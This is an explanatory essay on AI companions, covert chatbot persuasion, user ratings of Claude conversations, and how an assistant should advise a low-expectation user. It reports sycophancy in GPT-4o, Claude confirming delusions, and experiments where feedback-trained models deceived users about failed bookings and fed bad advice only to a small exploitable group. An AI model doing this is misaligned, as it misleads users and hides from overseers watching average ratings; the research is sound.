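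A larger experiment did include people without a chatbot. According to Fortune (2026), researchers in the CESifo economics network had half of 12,365 French adults hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot users found the conversations pleasant but reported feeling lonelier at the end.

### Lonely people who felt better

Other experiments have found benefits, especially for people who were already lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Stanford Social Innovation Review adds that companions helped people more than YouTube, video games or social media did, and that an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly. One of these experiments lasted a week and had a control group.

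The results don't necessarily conflict with the longer trials. Kirk and colleagues also found that a friendly chatbot improved people's moods right after a conversation, but that this benefit shrank over the month. An experiment that measures loneliness before and after one conversation would not detect that later change.

What the chatbot replaces also matters. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports an experiment with first-year students in which the stranger helped more with loneliness, although the chatbot seemed to ease negative moods. The researchers caution that this doesn't show chatbots do harm. A housebound man with nobody to text may be right to prefer a chatbot to an empty evening, and taking it away wouldn't give him a friend. But an AI would be wrong to infer from his use that he would turn down human company.

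### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

If a month of friendliness can change what people intend to do, a company might change their opinions the same way without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters, who used a specially built chatbot for everyday purposes. Some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

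| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.069) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Those who did hear its arguments still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. People in the covert group were also more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, which is a commercial drawback.

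This is good evidence against the idea that any chatbot can quietly rewrite its users' preferences, but it is less reassuring about companions. A chatbot instructed to promote a policy can do so only when a relevant subject comes up, whereas a friendly manner affects every reply. Velez and colleagues also measured opinions about a government programme, which people can hold without changing how they spend their evenings. Researchers could test whether a companion changes that by giving some people a friendly chatbot for a few months, giving others none, and then counting how often each group still rings their friends.

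## User ratings of Claude: approval of conversations that may weaken judgement

Users can give a conversation a thumbs-up in a second, whereas counting how often they ring their friends takes months. The companies that run chatbots collect these ratings in large numbers. A thumbs-up is an odd kind of preference, because the user approves of one conversation without seeing another to compare it with. Companies can still train on these ratings, so it matters which kinds of conversation users approve of.

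*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to find out how often a conversation could weaken a person's own judgement and how users rated the ones that could. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could falsely convince her that the land is only scrub. It could pressure her to give jobs more weight than she really thinks they deserve. Or it could write her a public comment that doesn't match what she thinks, which she submits because she is busy.

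Because a transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, the researchers mostly measured the potential for these things to happen, whether or not they did. They graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three measures. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the approximate rates.

| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
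| Beliefs about the facts | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to tell right from wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in many parts of life, to Claude | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates come from about 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models reviewed the conversations. A small model filtered out those with little relevance to the question, such as most coding help, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,000.

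To check the grading, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three measures and four risk factors such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus gave the same grade as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure means less than it seems to, because on a four-level scale a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The rates are therefore rough estimates, but they differ greatly between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential on one of the measures, compared with under 1% of those about software.

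The bigger limitation is that the researchers saw each conversation on its own. They couldn't tell whether someone who asks Claude what to text her boyfriend does so once a year or ten times a day, or whether she also asked her sister. Asking for exact words also doesn't always mean handing over the judgement. A man writing to his girlfriend in his second language might want an exact script because he knows what he wants to say.

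### Higher ratings, until some people acted

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions all had higher thumbs-up rates, and this pattern held across topics.

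People who press the button aren't typical users, and they may be approving of something else in the conversation, such as a well-written letter. Timing may also inflate approval of the worrying conversations, which became more common over the year as approval of Claude rose from about 76% to 84%. If they were twice as common from April 2025 as before, that alone would put their approval rate about a percentage point above the overall average, even if users in any given month liked them no better than other conversations. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this effect.

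The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened. Where users seemed to have taken on a false belief, ratings were still above average. Where they seemed to have acted against their own values, or made value judgements that weren't theirs, ratings were well below it. (The result for value judgements deserves little weight, because the researchers couldn't find a single clear example to test that classifier on.)

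Some of this contrast follows from how the classifiers work. They treated stated regret as one of the main signs that an action went against someone's values, and people who regret following advice tend not to give it a thumbs-up. Someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result wouldn't be in this group. So the low ratings show that people's ratings can change when they regret acting on what Claude wrote, not that they usually regret it.

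### People who were sorry and people who weren't

The summaries of these cases are more informative than the ratings. In one group of about 50, users had sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had written or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some ended up in worse arguments or found that the other person had blocked them.

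In another group of about 50, users had come to believe elaborate stories that Claude had confirmed, for instance that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some users then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most of them still believed the stories and didn't express regret.

The second group's higher ratings may not mean that it got better service. People can regret a text message as soon as they see the reply, or when they reread the message and notice that it doesn't sound like them. They can't regret a false belief until they stop believing it, and the AI has just given them a reason to keep believing it. Similarly, Bob, who became a conspiracy theorist in Carroll and colleagues' example, had no complaints about the videos he watched.

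We can roughly estimate how much an observer learns about an AI's influence by checking whether the person expresses regret in the same conversation. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that the influence was bad. We invented the probabilities of regret.

| | Chance of regret if the influence was bad | Chance of regret if it was harmless | Odds that it was bad, after regret | Odds that it was bad, after no regret |
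|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message she sent | 30% | 1% | 30 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| A belief she took on | 2% | 1% | 2 to 1 | 0.99 to 1 |

Regret about a message is strong evidence that something went wrong, but a lack of regret is only weak evidence that things went well, and hardly any evidence when it concerns a belief. An AI that assumed users were satisfied unless they complained would be least likely to notice its mistakes with the people it had misled most.

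Regret can also be mistaken. A woman who leaves a bad relationship may regret it that evening and be glad of it by the summer. "It wasn't me" is therefore better evidence than "I regretted it instantly", which might only mean that the reply was unkind. An observer can often check whether a belief is false by looking at the facts instead of the believer's feelings, as a doctor could have done for the widows at Singur.

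### A hungry user and a preference model

Companies don't usually train a model on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, also called a reward model. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations in which a user asks for something like a verdict or a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger batches, and checked whether these replies were more or less disempowering than average. If the preference model penalised disempowering replies, they should have become rarer as the batches grew, but their frequency changed little, if at all. The preference model was roughly neutral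 overall, though in some individual cases it gave the disempowering reply the higher score.

In one of these, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten, can't think straight, and asks the AI to "just decide for me". In the first reply, which scored 0.838, the AI tells him to stop, eat something, take ten minutes and then work for 45. In the second, which scored −0.139, it gives much the same advice but says that he knows his own situation best, and asks what sounds more doable. The size of the gap suggests that the model predicts most people would choose the first reply.

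I would also choose the first reply. The man asked a small question, got a sensible answer, and can presumably still plan his own afternoons. In the second reply, the AI begins by saying it would rather be helpful than just tell him what to do, which seems a poor way to treat someone who asked to be told. In other published examples, the two replies also give similar advice, and differ mainly in whether the AI hands the decision back at the end. Sharma and colleagues admit that their grader sometimes relied on such phrases alone, and sometimes graded similar replies differently for no apparent reason.

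These examples are therefore weak evidence that the preference model rewards anything harmful. The neutral overall result is more worrying, because the 360 conversations also included conspiracy theories, paranoia and people in crisis. If confirming a delusion scores the same as questioning it, training on those scores won't discourage an AI from confirming it.

### Do people just want to be told?

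Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may expose a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but they also mention that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People hand decisions to doctors, priests and older sisters, and often remain glad they did. The researchers accept that deferring isn't in itself disempowering. If users would still approve of deferring after careful thought, training the AI to keep handing decisions back to them would be paternalistic.

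A third explanation, which the paper doesn't set out but its data suggest, is that some people had nowhere better to turn. About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude came from people whose other support had collapsed. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) adds that some people said they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. For them, the alternative to a confident answer from Claude may have been no answer. As with the housebound man and his chatbot, their approval could be sincere and still be weak evidence of what they would choose if they had a good friend or a lawyer to ask.

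An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive either replies that settle their question or the same advice with the decision left to them. They would ask both groups how they felt about the replies immediately and again six months later, when participants knew how things had turned out. If the appeal is only short-term, approval of the decisive replies should fade. If people robustly want to defer, their approval should last, and they should also ask for decisive replies in advance, after hearing how those replies tend to affect people. To test the third explanation, researchers could give a random half of the participants free sessions with a human adviser and see whether they still wanted the AI to decide.

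None of this would work well for false beliefs. Someone who thinks the police are following her would approve of Claude's answer in advance, at the time and six months later, so the researchers would also have to find out whether her belief was true.

Sharma and colleagues' data can't settle the matter because nobody in their sample rated two versions of the same conversation. They found that mental health conversations made up more of the rated sample in months when more of them were worrying, with a correlation of 0.92. But any two things that rise over the same year will be correlated, so this doesn't show that people were returning for more such conversations. For software, whose share of the sample was falling, the correlation was −0.92.

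### When a company trains on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

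OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users first, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company relied on the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. This illustrates the problem with approval as evidence, because the same preference that helped distort the model in training was then used to judge whether it was ready. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

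OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. This makes sense, since a paid rater comparing two replies to a stranger's account of a quarrel has no stake in who was right, unlike a user who was part of it.

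Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a model mainly on user approval. They used small language models that had already had safety training, with other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds, the trained models were encouraging users in harmful plans and telling them that failed bookings had gone through, because those responses got a thumbs-up.

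More worryingly, when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them from the information it had about them, gave them bad advice, and behaved properly with everyone else. A company watching its average ratings would struggle to see this. If approval among that 2% rose from 50% to 100%, the overall rate would rise by one percentage point, which would look like a small improvement.

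Williams and colleagues mostly failed to fix the problem. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material, though it made the models look better on standard tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but in the booking task the model then began talking people out of the trip instead of lying about the booking.

These experiments used only simulated users, some of whom the researchers wrote to reward harmful replies. A real company would also combine approval with other signals, as OpenAI did. So the experiments don't measure how often models learn to treat a small group badly in practice, though they show that it can happen without anybody intending it. The severe cases in the Claude study were far rarer than 2%.

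### What the companies changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold a model back over its behaviour even if users in trials liked it. In August 2025, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was working on measuring whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term. It also said that if someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think it through rather than give her an answer. That is a sensible default if people defer on impulse, but it will annoy those who have already thought about the question and want an opinion.

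In a sample from March and April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations where people wanted personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back. Anthropic then invented relationship scenarios with the same kinds of pressure and trained new models on them. Another copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's written principles, so the grades didn't depend on users' approval. In a test built from real conversations that had gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on relationships as the model before it. The two models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic doesn't attribute all of the improvement to the new training.

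Reducing flattery won't fix everything, because an AI can tell people what to do without flattering them. Anthropic points out that the users in the Claude study weren't being pressured. They asked Claude what to do, and it told them. Overcorrecting could also make replies too negative. Anthropic found much less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

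Anthropic now wants to interview people some time after Claude has advised them, because a transcript can't show whether the advice changed their minds or whom they would have asked instead. Interviewers should be able to identify the woman who regrets sending the message, but they will have to ask about more than satisfaction with the advice to identify the woman who still thinks she is being followed.

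## An assistant for someone who expects little: the proposals compared

Unlike the people who asked Claude for guidance, someone who has learned to expect little may never raise the question that would help her most, so an assistant has to decide whether to raise it for her.

Suppose Carol cleans offices from five until nine every morning and asks an AI assistant to find her a second cleaning job for the evenings. A nearby hospital runs a sixteen-week course for laboratory assistants that pays trainees a wage, and Carol meets the entry requirements. People who finish usually get a hospital job, which would pay her about £3,000 a year more than two cleaning jobs. She has walked past a poster for the course many times, but she doesn't mention it to the assistant. If a friend asked her why, she would say "that is not for people like me".

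The assistant could serve the preference Carol has, the one she would have if she knew more, or her interests. It could follow the standards of a good adviser, or try to learn what she values. Or it could stay unsure what she wants and give her an easy way to find out.

### Four things Carol might mean

| What "not for people like me" might mean | What keeps her away | Would the facts change her mind? |
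|---|---|---|
| "They would turn me down" | A mistaken belief about her chances | Probably, since she meets the requirements |
| "I would feel out of place" | A cost of going | Perhaps, if she learned that other trainees used to be cleaners |
| "The place should go to someone cleverer" | A belief about what she deserves | Not by themselves |
| "I don't want that sort of job" | A preference, which may or may not be adaptive | No |

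Carol may not know which of these she means, and she could mean more than one. The assistant has even less information, because it has seen only her request for cleaning work and not the remark.

### Give her what she asked for

An assistant that serves Carol's stated or revealed preference would infer that she wants evening cleaning work. It would list three vacancies, with the pay and the time of the last bus home, and offer to write to the employers. This is useful, because she may need the money by the end of the month and she hasn't asked anyone to plan her life.

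Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, objects that preferences are a poor guide to what people want or deserve, because they adapt. People who have had few opportunities may "mistakenly believe that this is all they are entitled to hope for", which is close to the third reading of Carol's remark. He thinks an AI that responded only to such preferences could act on compromised data that reflects entrenched discrimination. He also points out that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people actually face. Nobody has ever offered Carol a place on a course, so she has never had to choose whether to take one.

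The damage could spread beyond Carol. If women on her estate keep asking for cleaning jobs and a system trains on their requests, it will learn to suggest cleaning to the next woman from that estate before she asks for anything.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to aim at satisfying human preferences while staying uncertain what those preferences are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), note that supporters of this approach recognise preference change as a difficulty. One of Russell's examples is a social media feed that gets more clicks by making its users more predictable. The eight formal objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared all have the same difficulty. Carol's case is less dramatic, because her assistant doesn't need to change her. If its developers score it on satisfied requests, her low expectations help it score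 well, because it can find her a cleaning job in a minute, while the course would take months and might end in disappointment.

A defender of preferences can reply that this assistant has misread Carol. She wants the money, and a second cleaning job is only her idea of how to get it. If the course is a better way, an assistant that cares about her preferences should tell her so. This reply fully covers the first reading of her remark. But Gabriel's objection still applies if Carol hears about the course and says again that it isn't for people like her. She has then stated a preference against it, and this assistant has no reason to doubt her.

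### What she would want if she knew more

The assistant could instead serve the preference Carol would have if she were informed and reasoned well. It would guess that she is wrong about her chances, so it would tell her that she meets the requirements, what the course pays and how many trainees get jobs. If she was only afraid that the hospital would turn her down, this may be all she needs.

But a person can keep an adapted want even after learning the facts. Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, argues that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while holding any aim, including one that harms them. Carol could know exactly what the trainee wage is and still feel that the place should go to someone cleverer.

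The philosopher Anita Superson made this criticism at length in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005). She argued that conditions such as full information don't exclude the desires of women who have come to want their own subordination. She proposed adding a condition, inspired by Kant, under which such desires are irrational for someone who appreciates that she is worth as much as anyone else. This would discount Carol's belief that she deserves less than other applicants, but the assistant would then be relying on a moral judgement as well as on facts about the course. Few people would reject that judgement, but it doesn't settle whether a woman who knows her own worth would rather clean offices or test blood.

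Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution, which works for people who are still learning what they like or correcting false beliefs. But they see no sense in which wants that have adapted to an oppressive environment are more informed or rational than the old ones, so the test can't be used to choose between them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences can't determine what counts as "full information". It is unclear, for example, whether it includes how it feels to be the only trainee over forty.

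If it does, the test may replace Carol with someone else. To know what laboratory work is like, she would have to do it for some time, and a woman who had done that would have different friends, different habits and probably different tastes. That woman might well recommend the course, but Carol could fairly answer that this woman is not her.

A common fix is to ask what the informed Carol would want for the actual Carol. That helps with practical matters, since the informed Carol would remember how tired she used to be by the evening. But she would still judge the two lives by tastes she had picked up in the laboratory, much as the labourer who has settled in the city prefers the city. The assistant also can't consult her, so it has to guess what she would want, and if it learned mostly from the writing of people with degrees, its guess may reflect how they think.

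### What is good for her

An assistant that served Carol's interests would base its answer on her circumstances instead of her request. It would infer that she is short of money, sleep and prospects, and that the course would give her more of all three. It would list the course first and the cleaning vacancies second, and might offer to fill in the application.

Gabriel thinks this approach has considerable merit. People disagree deeply about what it is rational to want, but much less about whether health, security, education, friendship and a sense of self-worth are good for us. Carol's low expectations don't change what is on that list. Edelman and colleagues describe a version by London and Heidari that defines well-being in terms of capabilities and functionings, which makes it possible to distinguish a trivial benefit from help that advances a person's life plans.

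How the assistant treats a refusal from Carol depends on whether it aims at her capabilities or at her well-being. If it aims to give her a real opportunity to train, it has finished once she knows about the course, can get there and can afford it, and she remains free to turn it down. But if it aims to make her better off, it has a reason to get round her refusal, perhaps by showing her only the worst of the cleaning jobs.

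The assistant also can't see much of her life. A trainee's wage might cost her a housing benefit, or the morning job might be where she sees her friends. A human adviser can make the same mistakes, but one who believed that every cleaner should retrain would meet only a few hundred clients a year, and the adviser in the next town might think differently. An AI assistant applies one opinion to everybody. Suppose 50,000 people in Carol's position use it, and retraining would suit 80% of them. If it steers them all into retraining, 10,000 people end up on a course that doesn't suit them. The advice could even confirm the belief it was meant to correct, that the course isn't for people like them, because if several hundred local cleaners apply for twenty places, most will be turned down.

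Gabriel thinks interests aren't enough, partly because an act such as stealing can be in a person's interest and still be wrong. He favours principles that can combine some user direction with objective limits, and wants a fair process for choosing them among people with different moral beliefs. Such limits would presumably stop the assistant from harming Carol, but it is less clear whether they would count saying nothing about the course as harm.

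### What a good adviser would do

We expect an employment adviser to find vacancies for Carol and to mention a paid course she qualifies for, as the adviser would to any client, but not to work out what she really wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should likewise follow the standards appropriate to their role, instead of taking anyone's preferences as their target.

On this view, the assistant needs to infer very little about Carol. It would tell her about the three jobs and the course and ask which she would like help with. The assistant that serves informed preferences has to suspect that Carol is misinformed before it mentions the course, and the one that serves her interests has to decide that her life could be better. An adviser who tells every eligible client about the course needs neither belief, and Carol needn't wonder what she did to prompt it.

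The paper suggests several standards for a general-purpose assistant. The assistant should not assume that it knows for certain what someone wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it should help her make an informed one and not pretend to know which option is better. It should leave room for her values to change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating her, and it should respect other people's values too.

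Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already have a way to train for this. When raters judge whether an answer is helpful, they are usually applying a standard rather than reporting what they would like for themselves, so a rater can expect more for Carol than Carol does. But the rater has to know the course exists. If both answers list only cleaning jobs, she will pick the better list, and her choice won't show that both left something out.

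Standards can also adapt to circumstances. A careers teacher in the 1950s who steered clever girls towards typing may have met the standards of the job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the standards to negotiate them, which should give people like Carol a say. But people who have learned to expect little may ask only for an assistant that does as it's told.

### An interview about what she values

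Edelman and colleagues, including Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan, want AI systems to use what they call thick models of value. Unlike a plain ranking, a thick model limits what can count as a value and represents things such as why someone holds it and how it supports her other values.

A method by Klingefjord and colleagues treats values as the criteria people pay attention to when they choose, leaving out those that are only a means to something else. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some at first wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and the result fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

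An assistant built this way might treat "not for people like me" as a slogan and ask Carol what she looks for in a job. If she says she likes to finish things properly, owe nobody anything and be home when her son gets in from school, the assistant would infer that these are her values. It could then tell her that laboratory work often requires finishing things properly and that trainees leave at three.

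This would help if Carol rejected the course because of an impression of it that had little to do with what she cares about. But the method depends on separating values from social pressure, and her wish to owe nobody anything may be both. She may be proud of her independence and also have learned as a child not to ask for help. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests that one value can improve on another by correcting the other's error or omission. Carol might accept such a correction if someone pointed out that a trainee's wage isn't charity. If she sees no error, the method provides no way to decide who is right.

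An assistant that looks for deeper values can also nearly always find one that the course would serve. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. And Carol had asked about evening jobs, so she might not welcome an interview about her values.

### Mention it once

In the last and most modest proposal, the assistant keeps several explanations of Carol's request in mind, finds her the cleaning jobs, and adds something like, "The hospital also pays people to train as laboratory assistants, and it looks as if you'd qualify. I can tell you more, or we can stick to cleaning." If she is interested, it helps her try the work before she commits. If she says no, it carries on with the cleaning jobs.

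An assistant can have good reason to mention the course to Carol even if it is almost certain that she prefers cleaning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the course would suit her, that it would gain her £3,000 a year if it did, and that she would turn it down if it didn't. The expected gain from mentioning it is then 0.2 × £3,000 = £600 a year, and she only has to read two sentences. Even if the assistant were 99% sure the course was wrong for her, the expected gain would be £30 a year.

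The same sum doesn't tell the assistant when to stop. Suppose that if the course would suit her, there is a 75% chance that she says yes each time it comes up. After one refusal, the chance that it would suit her falls to

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 6%

and the possible gain falls to about £176. After three refusals it is still about £12, which is plenty for two more sentences, so an assistant that relied on this calculation would nag her. The reasons to accept her answer have to come from elsewhere. By the fourth mention she may say yes to make it stop, and then her yes is poor evidence that she wants the course. She has also made a decision about her own working life, and she shouldn't have to defend it every time she looks for a job.

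The course should be easy to try because Carol can't judge it well from a description, and a morning in the laboratory would teach her more. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's argument that people who aspire to something act partly for reasons they don't yet fully grasp. The course should also be easy to leave because the assistant may be wrong. If Carol has to give up her cleaning job before finding out whether she likes laboratory work, the mistake could cost her months of rent. An assistant could look for an open day, or ask her employer whether she could take unpaid leave. It should also check her eligibility and her benefits before raising her hopes.

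Two sentences may be far too weak, however. In the Indian and Ethiopian experiments, aspirations rose after people saw others like themselves succeed. If Carol thinks the course isn't for people like her, an AI's assurance that it is may not persuade her. The AI could tell her, if it's true, that two of last year's trainees used to clean offices, or offer to put her in touch with one. That is more persuasive, but it also gives her relevant information and leaves the decision to her.

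"Once" needs a definition too. Once per conversation could mean every week for years, and only once ever would be too strict if the hospital later started an evening course. A sensible rule would be to raise the subject again only when something relevant has changed or when Carol brings it up.

All the proposals can justify the first mention, including the preference-based one if it considers what Carol wants the money for. They differ more over what to do when she understands the offer and turns it down.

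| What the assistant serves or follows | After she hears the facts and says no |
|---|---|
| Her preference | Stops, and records that she doesn't want training |
| Her informed preference | Stops if it thinks she has reasoned well, and otherwise keeps explaining |
| Her interests | Looks for another way to persuade her |
| The standards of a good adviser | Stops, and perhaps asks again at a yearly review |
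| A thick model of her values | Asks what the refusal says about what matters to her |
| Nothing it claims to be sure of | Stops, without concluding that she would refuse a different offer |

The last row is the best default for a stranger who can see so little of Carol's life. Its drawback is that some women whose wants have adapted will say no and stay where they are. Khader would prefer to talk the matter over with them, and a chatbot has time for that if Carol wants to talk. But the hospital and the government can do more about this problem than an assistant can, for example by sending former cleaners to recruit new trainees.

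### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The developers' rules allow most of these proposals. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. They ask Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being.

One of its examples closely matches Carol's case. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in some code, Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work. By the same reasoning, Claude should find Carol her cleaning jobs and tell her about the course, but not start the application.

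Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life and to give weight to her long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". They say Claude shouldn't assume too much about what she "really" wants, and they list lecturing and condescension as faults.

The constitution accepts forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if they have said that they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

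Carol has never said that she wants to improve her abilities, possibly because she expects so little. If Claude waited for people to say so, it would do least for those who had given up. The constitution doesn't require it to wait, but what it does for Carol depends heavily on what it thinks it can reasonably infer.

Edelman and colleagues would see this as a typical weakness of values written as plain text, which they say include Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec. Such text doesn't fix what its words mean or how they fit together. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. In Carol's case, "autonomy" could likewise support giving her only what she asked for or telling her about every option she has.

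Anthropic deliberately leaves much of this open because it thinks rigid rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in someone's interest, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A model trained always to recommend courses to cleaners might similarly learn to look down on them.

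OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both values are reasons to tell Carol about the course, and agency is also a reason not to press her to take it.

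The revision also adds guidance on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's idea of what someone intends and prefers. Context could help Carol if the assistant remembered that she once enjoyed chemistry. But it could also hold her back. After she has asked for cleaning work five times, the model may conclude that she wants cleaning work, when all five requests could come from the same low expectations.

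Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one, philosophically and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Carol's case is difficult mainly after she says no, so an example that stopped at the first mention of the course would be one of the easy ones.

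### When the assistant has shaped her reflection

Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, but an assistant may take part in that reflection. Suppose Carol talks to her assistant most evenings for three months. One version often praises her for being steady and dependable, and she comes to feel that she was right to ignore the poster. Another often remarks on how quickly she learns, and she enrols. If either version then asks whether she approves of its influence, she may well say yes.

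Lang calls this kind of danger the interference problem. An AI adviser that tries to describe a user's values may change them, especially if she thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself. The description becomes true if she believes it and lives by it. The risk is greatest for people who consult the adviser constantly, are easily impressed or have few other people to talk to. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about long conversations, in which it becomes hard to separate what a user would have said she wanted anyway from what the model suggested and she accepted.

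Carol's endorsement is evidence that an influence was good only if she would have been less likely to endorse a bad one. This example uses invented numbers and starts with even odds that the course suits her.

| Who she talks it over with | Chance she endorses the course if it suits her | Chance if it doesn't | Odds that it suits her, after she endorses it | Odds that it suits her, after she doesn't |
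|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends with mixed opinions | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| An assistant that favours the course | 95% | 85% | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

Once the assistant can persuade nearly everyone, Carol's approval provides almost no evidence. Her refusal is still informative, because she has resisted the assistant's attempts to persuade her. This is another reason to accept a refusal from someone who has heard the case for the course. If the assistant had instead spent three months praising her steadiness, we would learn little from her contentment with cleaning but a lot from a sudden wish to train.

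Lang's remedy is for the adviser and the user to reason together. The adviser keeps one model of who she is and another of who she would like to be, and tries to help her close the gap. It tells her what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like that person, not what is right. When she changes her mind, it asks why, and asks for more justification if the change is abrupt and significant. Both have to be able to give their reasons, so she can dispute them.

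Openness of this kind makes hidden steering harder, but the remedy suits people with high aspirations better than it suits Carol, who may aspire only to clean faster. If she announced one evening that she wanted to work in a laboratory, the adviser would treat this as an abrupt and significant change and ask her to account for it, as her relatives may already do. Lang allows that a new aspiration can begin before someone can defend it, so the adviser shouldn't always side with her settled view. It could ask Carol for less justification when the new plan is easy to abandon.

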